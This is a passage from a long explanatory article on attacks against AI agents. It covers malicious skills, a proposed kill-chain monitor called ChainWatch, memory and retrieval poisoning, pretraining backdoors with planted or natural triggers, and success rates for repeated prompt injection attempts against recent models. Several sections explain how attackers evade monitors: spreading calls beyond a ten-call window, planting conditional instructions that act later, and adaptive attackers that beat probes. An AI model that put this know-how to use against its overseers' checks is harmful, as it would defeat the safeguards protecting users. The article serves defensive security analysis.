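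Another of their cases skips half the stages in their chain. Someone published an OpenClaw "skill" (a package of instructions that adds to what the agent can do) and described it as a source of financial data that required users to install another program first. That program was malware. The agent would pass this on as a normal requirement. A user who believed it would run the malware themselves, so the attacker wouldn't need the agent to execute a command, obtain credentials or gain higher privileges. OpenClaw's controls on what the agent may run would have no effect.

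Like Lockheed Martin's 2011 model, NVIDIA's chain and the promptware chain list defences for each stage. Both omit the other half of the Lockheed method, in which analysts study blocked attempts to learn what an intruder reuses. This may be because the newer chains describe what can happen to a kind of product, whereas the Lockheed analysts were following particular groups. Without that half, the chains include no way for defenders to improve from one attempt to the next, which the original model relied on when attackers kept coming back.

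### Detecting an attack by its progress

ChainWatch is based on the idea that an order attackers usually follow can help detect them, even if they don't have to follow it. It is for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024 for connecting AI agents to outside tools and data.

Existing defences for MCP mostly examine one tool call or one server at a time, so an attacker can evade them with a series of calls that each look harmless. For example, an agent might list its tools, read some settings and post a message, which together could amount to stealing a password. Narayan and colleagues cite earlier tests in which such sequences succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model.

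ChainWatch would sit between the agent and its tool servers and record every call and response. It would convert each call into 20 numbers. Five show the type of action: reading, writing, executing, using the network or changing a configuration. One is a sensitivity score for the call's parameters, which is higher for passwords than for file paths. Four describe the flow of data, for example whether the call contains something from an earlier response. Three concern timing. The last seven describe warning signs in the response, such as text that reads like an instruction, or a tool whose definition has changed since the user approved it.

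A hidden Markov model then assigns each call to one of the six stages. This is a statistical model for situations in which the thing of interest, here the stage, can't be observed directly but affects something that can. It uses the probability π that a session starts in a given stage, the probability *A* of moving from one stage to another, and the probability *B* of seeing particular features in a given stage. For a series of stages *s* and a series of observed features *v*, the joint probability is

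*P* = π(*s*<sub>1</sub>) × *B*(*v*<sub>1</sub> given *s*<sub>1</sub>) × *A*(*s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>2</sub>) × *B*(*v*<sub>2</sub> given *s*<sub>2</sub>) × …

and so on for each further call. A standard algorithm finds the series of stages with the highest *P*.

The same call can therefore get a different label depending on what came before it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent is twice as likely to read a file during escalation as during trust building. If the previous call belonged to trust building, the chance of moving to escalation might be 5% and the chance of staying in trust building 80%. The odds are then 8 to 1 that reading the file is still part of trust building. If the previous call contained an injection, the chance of moving to escalation might be 50% and the chance of going back to trust building 10%. The odds are then 10 to 1 that reading the file is part of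 escalation.

Finally, five rules check the last ten calls for suspicious patterns. Two of them block the pending call and raise a critical alert. The first applies when the agent reads something at a late stage and sends that data over the network within five calls, and the second applies when it changes a configuration at the fourth stage or later. The other three, which only warn a person, cover sensitive access straight after reconnaissance, sensitive data flowing through two or more servers, and a jump of two or more stages at once.

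### One theft, call by call

Narayan and colleagues trace five attacks from earlier research through this design. In one, an attacker posts a malicious issue (a public bug report or comment) in a GitHub repository. A developer's agent reads it and copies private code into a public pull request (a proposed code change).

| Call | What the agent does | Assigned stage | Response under the published rules |
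|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the developer's repositories | 1, reconnaissance | None |
| 2 | Reads the issue with the hidden instructions | 3, injection | Warning for a jump of two stages |
| 3 | Reads a private file | 4, escalation | None |
| 4 | Tries to open a public pull request containing the file | 6, exfiltration | Critical alert, and the call is blocked |

The paper mentions only the alert at the fourth call, but by its own definition, the rule about jumps should already have produced a warning at the second, before the agent had read anything private. Either way, the design would stop the theft at the last moment if it assigned the right stages.

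A legitimate task could look much the same. A developer might ask the agent to read a private file, correct a mistake in it and open a pull request in the same private repository. The agent would again read a file and then send its contents over the network. ChainWatch's decision to block this would depend on whether it treated the reading as escalation, and the paper gives no figures for judging how likely that is. The hidden Markov model has no state for ordinary work, so it must assign every call to one of the six attack stages. It would presumably assign innocent calls to trust building, whose listed features are harmless behaviour and low sensitivity.

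In two of the other scenarios, the published result doesn't follow from the rules. One is a bank fraud in which the agent checks a balance, lists payees, adds the attacker as a payee and transfers money. The paper says the transfer would trigger the rule about reading and then sending, but no step in the sequence is a late-stage read. In the other, a server changes a tool's definition and redirects a victim's private messages. The paper reports a critical alert from the rule about jumps, but that rule can only give a warning. Under the rules as written, a person would have to notice a warning in time to stop either attack.

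The statistical model also conflicts somewhat with the rules. Narayan and colleagues expect attacks to progress gradually, so they make jumps of more than two stages unlikely in the model. The software would therefore tend to mislabel the stage when an attack did make a big jump, which is one of the things the rules are meant to catch. With data from real sessions, engineers could estimate the size of this effect and correct for it.

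ChainWatch is an untested "design specification", as its authors call it, and the feature values in their scenarios are illustrative. They couldn't test it properly because no existing dataset had labelled sessions in which harmless-looking calls build up to an attack. They plan to start testing with MCP-SafetyBench, a set of multi-turn tests. The general approach has a longer record in ordinary network security, and they cite a survey of 181 methods for detecting multi-step attacks there.

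Whether such a system is usable will probably depend on its false alarm rate. As with the FBI's search for insiders, real attacks are likely to be a tiny share of what the system examines, so even a low error rate could produce far more false alarms than real detections. The authors expect that the rule about several servers could flag legitimate work, since many office tasks involve more than one service.

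Detection of this kind relies on weaker assumptions about the kill chain than prevention does. Blocking one stage stops an attack only if the attacker can't succeed without that stage. Detection only requires that attacks tend to progress differently from ordinary work, which researchers can measure. An attacker who skips a stage may even be easier to detect if the jump is unusual.

An attacker can still avoid the rules by going slowly. Narayan and colleagues chose a window of ten calls because the documented attacks took between four and seven, and they assume that attackers don't know the window size. But an attacker could put a dozen harmless calls between reading a file and sending it without knowing that size. An attack that plants instructions in an agent's memory in one session and acts on them in another would be even harder to detect, because the two halves would never appear in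 the same window.

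## Compromise through memory, retrieval and retraining

An attacker can plant instructions in one session and benefit from them in another, because what an agent reads, writes or saves can later become its input. What people write online can also enter the next model's training data. The kill chain runs in one direction, so these feedback loops are a hard test of its assumption that attacks follow a fixed order. The loops also differ in how long an attack can last and how a defender removes it.

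| Loop | What goes in | When it takes effect | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output returns as input | Text from an email, web page or tool result | Usually in the same session, within a few steps | Ending the session, if the agent saved nothing |
| Memory or document store | A note, document or message that the agent can read later | When the agent recalls the item or loads its memory | Deleting the item and its copies, and ending any session that has read it |
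| Retraining | Web pages, user messages or other training data | After the release of the new model, often only when a trigger appears | Returning to a clean model, and removing the data before training again |

### When output returns as input

Suppose an assistant looking for a delivery date opens an email that contains an attacker's instruction to search for contracts. If it follows the instruction, the email, its own decision to search and the contracts it found all become part of the record it uses to choose its next step. This may make it more likely to continue the attacker's task, since Ye and colleagues found that models follow injected text far more often when it resembles their own reasoning.

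The harm usually comes within a few steps, but an attacker can delay it. Some developers have the agent make a plan before it reads any untrusted text, and don't let it change the plan afterwards. Schneier and colleagues describe a way round this defence, in which the injected text leaves a conditional instruction in the application's main context and the agent acts on it only when the user later sends an ordinary message. A monitor that checked the agent's actions just after it read the injected text would find nothing wrong.

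Ending the session clears the attacker's text from the context, but it doesn't recall a message the agent has already sent. When the context is compacted, the attacker's instruction may survive in the summary after the email itself is gone. A defender who searches the new context for the original wording could miss it.

The kill chain still fits this loop reasonably well. A model can't follow an instruction it hasn't read, so each step depends on earlier ones, even though the model reads and acts several times during the attack.

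### Planted items that wait

Memory and document stores cause more trouble because the attacker's text can remain after the session ends. In NVIDIA's example of the malicious forum post, every later question on the same subject can trigger the attack again. Even if a moderator deletes the post, the copy in the application's database may remain.

Schneier and colleagues call this retrieval-dependent persistence. Whether the attack starts again depends on what people ask, so it is a matter of chance. In retrieval-independent persistence, the text sits in a memory that the application loads into every session, such as ChatGPT's saved memories. In their survey, six attacks persisted this way and nine depended on retrieval.

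The difference can be large. Suppose each query has a 2% chance of retrieving a poisoned document, and the model follows the document 10% of the times it reads it. If the queries are independent, the chance that the attack works at least once in 100 queries is

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.1)<sup>100</sup>,

or about 18%. If the same text is in a memory that the application loads into 100 sessions, the chance is 1 − 0.9<sup>100</sup>, which is almost 100%. Real queries aren't independent, of course. One team may ask about the document's subject every day and another may never do so. In a shared store, the queries of all its users count.

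Schneier and colleagues write that retrieval-independent persistence "guarantees" reactivation, but it guarantees only that the text enters the model's context again. The text may still have no effect. NVIDIA recommends recalling memories only when they are relevant to the user's request. A poisoned memory would then behave more like a poisoned document and have fewer chances to do harm, but it would still be stored.

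An attacker may not need direct access to the memory store. Chu reports that an attack called MINJA planted entries in an agent's memory using only queries, with 98.2% success. That figure doesn't measure how often the entries later caused harm. There is less evidence of long delays outside the laboratory. Chu reports a production incident in which a retrieved document corrupted an agent's memory and influenced an unrelated session weeks later, but cites no source. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey, which covers work up to April 2026, tests attacks that build up across sessions or lie dormant in a model's weights.

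Deleting the planted document removes the attack from later sessions if the agent can only read the store. An agent that can also write to the store may have saved the instruction in its own words, and a search for the attacker's text won't find that copy.

### A count of 284 attacks

*Agents of Chaos*, a review published in November 2026, gives some idea of how often published attacks involve a delay. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues screened 186 sources and kept 98, including research papers, security advisories and incident reports. They identified 284 separate attacks on AI agents and sorted them into eight classes by the main cause of the compromise.

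Class C3, memory and retrieval poisoning, includes only attacks that can't work without the poisoned memory or store. Of its 34 attacks, 31 take effect when the agent retrieves or recalls the planted item. Class C5 covers backdoors, which are hidden behaviours activated by a particular trigger. All 19 of its attacks take effect when the trigger appears.

These figures are less striking than they look because, as Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge, a backdoor is by definition set off by a trigger. Similarly, an attack in C3 needs a poisoned store, so it will nearly always take effect when the agent reads from that store. The comparison with other classes is more informative. Of the 57 prompt injection attacks, 52 take effect when the agent processes the attacker's content. But 53 of the 70 attacks on tools take effect only when the agent selects or uses the tool, so delays aren't limited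 to attacks on memory.

The exact counts could easily have been different. Two people coded the sources independently. One recorded 280 attacks and the other 251, but only 164 of their 367 distinct records matched. When both classified the same attack, they chose the same class 79% of the time. They disagreed, for example, about a backdoor that took effect while an agent was using a tool, which one coder filed under tools and the other under backdoors. It was later classified as a backdoor after a check against the source and the coding rules, because the backdoor caused the damage that appeared in the tool. The counts also describe what researchers publish, which may differ a lot from what attackers do.

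Truong-Le and colleagues present a six-stage lifecycle in which persistence comes fifth, after the attack has taken effect. Both this order and the one in NVIDIA's chain are wrong for memory poisoning, which both groups treat as a main type of attack, because the planted item has to persist before it can take effect.

The review also covers 452 safeguards, of which 247 are meant to prevent attacks and 141 to detect them. Only 14 repair a compromised system, for example by cleaning its memory or removing poisoned documents, and two more deal with recovery after an incident. Lockheed Martin's analysts left "restore" out of their table of defences in 2011, and researchers on agents have largely neglected restoration too.

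Many of the safeguards are also untested. The sources link safeguards to attacks in 660 pairs but tested only 278 of these directly, and Truong-Le and colleagues rated the protection as strong in 32. For example, filtering out unusual text and rewording the user's query each gave limited protection against AgentPoison, an attack that plants content in an agent's document store.

### Attacks on learning

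Long before there were AI agents, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues proposed a taxonomy in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006) that distinguishes attacks on learning from attacks on a trained model. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017) explains that, in this taxonomy, a causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack targets the model in use.

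Memory poisoning falls between exploratory and causative attacks. It is exploratory in that the attacker changes none of the model's weights, but the system may behave differently from then on, as it would after a causative attack.

Spam filters were an early target because they learn from email, which anyone can send. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. A more focused attack stopped victims from receiving particular emails. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew Tay, a Twitter chatbot, within a day of its launch because users had got it to post offensive messages.

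The 2017 paper says that carefully selecting and protecting training data can prevent causative attacks. This is hard to do for a language model because its developer trains it on a vast amount of text from the public web.

### How few documents are enough

Researchers used to assume that to poison a language model, an attacker would have to control a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1%, which is an unrealistic amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document had ordinary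 text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the phrase.

With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. With 250, it worked on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. In fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than the number of clean ones, even when the clean ones increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

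Making a model produce gibberish is a much simpler goal than making it steal data, however. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could make a frontier model leak data. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors survive post-training, the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

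Anthropic's own account of the study says that attackers' main difficulty is getting their text into the training data at all. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard this is for comments on web pages. They simulated the process on saved pages, so they posted nothing on real sites. Of the pages they sampled, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to select training data. Each figure is conditional on the previous step, so they can be multiplied:

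0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

This part of the attack is a chain, because a comment that fails at any step never reaches the model. At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. But most of those attempts fail because the page has no comments, and an attacker can skip such pages. Based on the last two figures alone, about 6,300 comments would be enough if a crawler later visited all the pages.

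Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs.

### From a poisoned page to a harmful action

A year after the 250-document study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor could survive clean post-training and make an agent run an attacker's command when it saw a trigger. The researchers trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them from poisoned documents. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer.

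Each trigger was either a rare string that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it, or a type of file path that would occur naturally on a particular company's computers. The table gives the share of prompts on which an agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries.

| Model size | Naturally occurring trigger | Planted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
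| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The naturally occurring trigger is a problem for any kill chain that begins with an injected prompt. The user's own request contains the trigger, so there is no malicious input to block once the agent is in use.

The attack needed far more than 250 documents to reach these rates, since the 0.1% share amounts to about 500,000. With 2,500 documents, the planted trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. The backdoor produced one fixed command, and it isn't known whether an attacker could plant behaviour that adapts to the situation.

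Right after the first stage of training, the backdoor hardly showed, because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. It learned that format during the developer's own clean training, and the success rate for the naturally occurring trigger in the largest model rose to 92.0%. Two further stages of clean training barely changed that rate. A defender who inspected the raw model soon after the poisoning would therefore have found little sign of the backdoor.

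General tests of ability don't help either. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that at higher levels of poisoning, general loss of quality grows roughly as *C*ε<sup>*a*</sup>, where ε is the poisoned share of the data and *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. General damage therefore depends on the share of poisoned text, whereas Souly and colleagues' backdoor depended on the number of poisoned documents. An attacker who needs only a few documents can plant a backdoor without making the model noticeably worse.

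It is unclear whether larger models are more at risk. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the backdoor worked better in larger models. Graf and colleagues found the opposite with a different kind of poison, which made models favour one company over another. After clean instruction training, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. All these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

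The surest remedy is to return to a version of the model that never trained on the poisoned documents. If the documents entered at the first stage of training, this may mean training again from scratch. The developer also has to exclude them from the new data, because they may still be online. None of these studies tested what happens when a developer trains a new model on text that a compromised one has written.

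### The memory loop as a chain and as a graph

Take an assistant that keeps notes and loads them at the start of every session. An attacker sends it an email, the assistant saves the attacker's instruction as a note, and in a later session it acts on the note. As a chain, the attack looks like this:

```
malicious email → context → saved note → later context → harmful action
```

The assistant may also update its notes at the end of each session, and so save the instruction again. A graph can show this as a cycle:

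```
malicious email ──→ context ──→ harmful action
                     │   ↑
                     ↓   │
                   saved note
```

Once the note exists, deleting the email alone does not stop the attack, although in the chain it looks like breaking the first link. The graph shows that the note puts the instruction into the context and the assistant writes it back to the note. Ending the session clears the context, but the next session loads the note. Deleting the note can also fail if a session is still open, because the assistant can save the instruction again.

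The defender therefore has to clear the memory store as well as end the session. The safest order is to stop the assistant from writing to its memory, end all open sessions, delete the note and the email, and only then restart it. If the email stays in the inbox, the assistant may read it again and begin the cycle again.

The delay also affects backups. Suppose the assistant saved the note in March and leaked data in May. A team that restored the assistant's memory from the day before the leak would restore the note too. The team needs a copy from before the note was saved, and logs that go back far enough to show when that was. If the company also trains models on its users' conversations, it should check whether the instruction has entered the training data, since clearing the memory won't remove it from there.

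The cycle makes it harder to reconstruct an attack using the kill chain. An analyst who finds the instruction in the context can infer that something put it there, but it could have come from the email or the note. If the analyst traces it to the note, they know how it came back but still have to find out how it first got in. NVIDIA's advice to track data from its source would help, because the record would show what the assistant had read before it wrote the note.

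### Giving the chain a loop

A supporter of the kill chain can reply that attackers may go through it more than once. NVIDIA's iterate/pivot loop already allows for this. An investigator can also write out any cycle as a sequence, because each event depends on an earlier one. In the example, the first session contains the email, the context and the note, and the second contains the note, the context and the action.

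This reply works well for reconstructing an attack, but it helps less with planning a defence, because the sequence has no fixed length and the same stage can appear several times. An alert about a saved note might mean that the attack has just begun or that it has been running for months. Blocking one harmful action leaves the note in place, where it can cause another later.

Requiring a person's approval before the assistant saves anything based on untrusted text is one of the more effective blocks. It prevents the cycle in the example from forming, and ending the session is then enough to clear the instruction from the assistant's working context. NVIDIA recommends this kind of approval for writes that could affect a shared system. However, people would have to read the requests carefully, and an assistant that takes notes all day would produce a lot of them. Approval also wouldn't stop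 an outsider who can add documents to the store directly, as the forum poster did.

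## Repeated attempts and the odds of success

Once a patch removes a software flaw, later attempts can't exploit it either, so Hutchins and colleagues could reasonably say that a single mitigation can stop an intrusion. Few defences for AI agents are as dependable. A model may ignore an injected instruction today and follow it tomorrow, so an attacker who fails has a good reason to try again.

### Why the same text can fail and then work

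A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a model has just read an email containing an injected instruction and has a 3% chance of starting a reply that follows it, the same email will work about three times in a hundred. The context also varies, since the agent may read the email alone or among ten others, and users word their requests differently.

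Schneier and colleagues list determinism as a difference between prompt injection and SQL injection. A database that runs an injected command once will run it again, but a model may respond differently to the same injected text.

Small tests by Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* show the effect. They gave an agent a secret code and told it not to reveal the code. One malicious input extracted the code in one run out of five, and the rate stayed the same after they added more instructions and then an output filter. In a test with several agents, a request for a secret failed in all five runs when made once, but worked in three runs out of five when repeated up to 15 times per run.

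A success rate of 6% per try would fit both of the last results. At that rate, five tries all fail 73% of the time, but 15 tries include at least one success about 60% of the time. Five runs are too few to measure a rate, the models were small, and repeating a request within one conversation may also make the model more likely to comply. But a defender who sees an attack fail five times still has little evidence that it would keep failing over more tries.

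### The arithmetic of trying again

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

At *p* = 1%, the attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, a 50% chance in 69, and a 63% chance in 100. The seven-stage chain in which each defence blocks 30% of attempts lets 8.2% of them through, so over 30 attempts the attacker has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

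Adding an eighth defence of the same strength cuts the success rate per attempt to 5.8%. The attacker then needs about 43 attempts instead of 30 for the same 92% chance of success. The value of the extra defence depends on how hard it is for the attacker to make those 13 additional attempts, and is almost nothing if they are easy.

This calculation assumes that an attacker who fails has to start again from the first stage. Sometimes the attacker can continue from the stage that failed. For example, a poisoned note in an agent's memory gets another chance to cause harm in every session that loads it. If the attacker gets up to three tries at each of the seven stages and keeps any progress, they pass each stage with probability 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, and the whole chain about 83% of the time. Three attempts that each start from the first stage would succeed only 23% of the time. Persistence therefore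 makes the other stages easier to pass, as well as making the attack last longer.

### Some targets are harder than others

Real attempts aren't independent draws with the same odds. In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan tested strong prompt injections against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a success rate of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If every attempt had a 4.7% chance, the formula would predict 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100.

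The formula is inaccurate because it assumes every target has the average odds. If instead 37% of the targets resist every attempt, and each attempt on the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of success, the predicted success rates are 4.7%, 34% and 63%, very close to the measured results. Other mixtures would fit three numbers equally well, but they would show the same general pattern, in which the weak targets fall early and later attempts are mostly wasted on strong ones.

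This is good news for some defenders, since extra attempts don't always improve an attacker's odds. But a company usually doesn't know whether its particular agent, in its particular job, is a weak target or a strong one, and it can't work that out from the average.

### Measured rates for recent models

Gray Swan's current benchmark uses attacks from public competitions, in which people tried to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise a system or spend money without permission. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results for 1,804 of these attacks in 37 scenarios. The success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, gives a figure for a nearly identical set of 1,810 attacks.

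| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | Safeguards during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | General misuse filters, but none specific to prompt injection |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | The same |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | Safeguards on |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Public version, which may include extra safeguards |

The safeguards differ, so small gaps between companies' scores mean little. Improvement within a company is easier to see. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 27.0% on the same benchmark. Anthropic has already replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A newer version does not necessarily resist injections better.

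The averages also cover very different kinds of work. The attacker succeeded within 15 attempts in 4.1% of cases when Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it was coding, and 0.0% when it used other tools.

A more important limit is that the benchmark measures only how well a model resists attacks that people wrote for other models. Gray Swan picked attacks that had worked on several models, and Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitors had not targeted, because attacks are often tailored to a model and targeted models do worse. An attacker who studied Fable 5.1 itself would probably do better than 1%.

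Tests with more attempts suggest that models' resistance to attack has improved greatly in at least one setting. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its screen. By the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In September, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 14 such scenarios against Fable 5.1. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, each in a different scenario, and extra safeguards made no difference to the rate. The two tests may have used different attackers and scenarios, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

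### When the attacker has practised

Anthropic warns that testing with a fixed set of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", since a model may resist those attacks and still fail against new ones. Adaptive tests use attackers that learn from their failures. Gray Swan built two automated attackers for coding tasks and trained both on 40 scenarios. The second trained for longer and on a wider range of attacks. In the final test, each attacker had 200 attempts at each of the same 40 scenarios.

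Anthropic ran the tests with and without probes, which inspect what a tool returns and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All the models had reasoning turned on.

| Model | First attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
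|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70%, 31 of 40 | 86.87%, 40 of 40 | 34.09%, 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 of 40 | 19.47%, 36 of 40 | 15.76%, 35 of 40 |

The first attacker succeeded against Opus 5 less than 3% of the time, while the stronger attacker succeeded in about 91% of its attempts at the same tasks. The model hadn't changed, so the low rate in the first test was partly due to the first attacker's weakness.

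The probes provide the most direct evidence on whether one block ends an attack. They cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 by four-fifths, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. For Fable 5.1, they cut the rate by more than three-quarters and prevented any success in two scenarios. The probes are therefore very useful to a company that expects one attempt, but they offer little protection against an attacker this good if the company allows 200 attempts.

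The results for Fable 5.1 also show how one defence can undermine another. Anthropic runs a filter that looks for requests related to cyber attacks and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker and no probes, about 64% of requests went to the older model, including every successful attack. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other attacks, because the filter may have passed on the most dangerous ones. But a diagram with a single box for "the model" would not have shown that the weak point was Opus 4.8, which was only involved because of the filter.

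Anthropic rightly calls these conditions highly permissive. The attackers practised on the exact scenarios in the test, whereas a criminal rarely has a copy of the victim's system. The rates are best read as what a well-prepared and very patient attacker might achieve, not as a forecast for an ordinary office assistant.

Other research supports the view that adaptive attacks get through defences that had seemed strong. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), which Anthropic cites, reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. OpenAI compared its automated attacker, GPT-Red, with human testers on prompt injections against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. Some of that gap could come from GPT-Red making more attempts, since a program doesn't get tired, but the effect for a defender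 is the same.

Conley and Chang (2026) found in *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the network equipment company Cisco, that models rank differently in single-message tests than in longer conversations. They argue that the single-message rate alone may not be enough for security decisions. Cisco sells security products and may benefit from that conclusion, but rankings also change with the test in Anthropic's figures. Sonnet 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against both attackers in coding without probes, but worse when operating a computer through its screen.

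Learning also raises an attacker's odds of success over repeated attempts. Suppose an attacker's chance starts at 1% and grows by a tenth after every failure. Within 30 attempts, this attacker succeeds about 82% of the time, compared with 26% for one who never improves. In real tests, hard targets flatten the success curve while learning steepens it, so a defender has to measure the success rate at 200 attempts and can't calculate it from the rate at one.

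### Limiting the number of tries

A defender who can't make each attempt fail can still try to reduce the number of attempts. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts make detection more likely. If each failed attempt carries a probability *d* that the defender notices and shuts the attacker out for good, an attacker who would otherwise keep trying forever succeeds with probability

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

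With *p* at 1% and *d* at 5%, the attacker eventually succeeds 17% of the time. Without detection, the attacker would be certain to succeed eventually. If *p* rises to 8.2% and *d* stays the same, the attacker's chance rises to 64%. Prevention and detection therefore depend on each other. Probes that lower *p* give the defender more failed attempts to notice, but a low *p* only delays the attacker unless a team responds to those failures.

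The formula depends heavily on the attempts ending for good. Blocking an account ends them only if the attacker can't open another one. With indirect injection, there may be no account to block, because the attacker has only sent an email or edited a web page.

An attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims. Based on Anthropic's own figures, a malicious email with a 0.1% success rate sent to a thousand inboxes would compromise one agent on average, although Anthropic writes that such an email "compromises every agent that summarizes it". If the outcomes were independent, the chance of compromising at least one agent would be 63%. They probably aren't independent when the inboxes use the same model, so the attacker is more likely to get either no successes or several than if they were.

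Still, each victim sees only one attempt, so limits on repeated failures would not apply. Only someone who can see many inboxes, such as the email provider or the model's developer, could tell that there had been a thousand attempts. The original kill chain assumes that the organisation under attack can collect and study failed attempts, but here they may be spread across a thousand organisations that don't share information with each other.

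### Whether repetition is still a liability

Lockheed argued that an intruder who keeps trying also keeps reusing parts of earlier attacks, which gives the defender more to recognise. Whether this holds for agents depends on which parts of an attack recur.

The wording of a malicious instruction is a poor indicator of an attack because anyone can have a language model produce a hundred versions of it in a minute. Schneier and colleagues call promptware polymorphic, meaning that it can change form while doing the same job. A filter for known phrases will catch attackers who don't rewrite their instructions, and there may be many of them. In Anthropic's browser tests, attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 still worked on newer models when the extra safeguards were off. Attackers don't need to change wording that works, but they can easily do so once a filter starts to catch it.

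Defenders learn from attacks that have been used, though those who learn are often not those under attack. Schneier and colleagues write that any particular jailbreak becomes less effective as vendors update their models and filters. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red and retests them on jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. On its internal tests of indirect injection, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. If each test were an independent attempt, an attacker would need about 330 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, up from about 18.

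That progress supports the idea that failed attacks can strengthen a defence, but it is usually slower than the blocking that Lockheed's analysts did from one day to the next. A developer can update a filter between releases, but training a more resistant model takes longer, and the company that runs the agent usually can't do that training itself. In the meantime, an attacker can try thousands of times.

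Other parts of an attack are harder to change than its wording. An instruction to steal messages can be phrased in many ways, but the agent must still use a tool to send them to a destination the attacker controls. The attacker may also need an account to post the malicious text or receive the money. The attacker can replace accounts and addresses, but this takes time. The tool action is the most stable of these parts because the attacker is limited to the tools the developer gave the agent. It is also the hardest to use as an indicator, since legitimate work also involves sending messages and changing files.

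One of Anthropic's tests suggests that watching actions helps. The company's "auto mode" combines the probes, which check incoming text, with a second filter that blocks dangerous tool calls. In 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts at each, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in ten scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode. For Fable 5, the number fell from 18 to one. These results look much better than those from the coding test, which used the probes alone.

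The comparison isn't fair, however, because the browser attacks were written for an older model and the attacker had ten attempts at each scenario instead of 200. Anthropic also didn't report how well the action filter works without the probes. It says that an attack would have to defeat the two layers "independently", but they may well fail on the same attacks, as Frei found that many security products do. Zero successes in 1,100 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of about 0.3%, which would give an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once in roughly 250 independent attempts.

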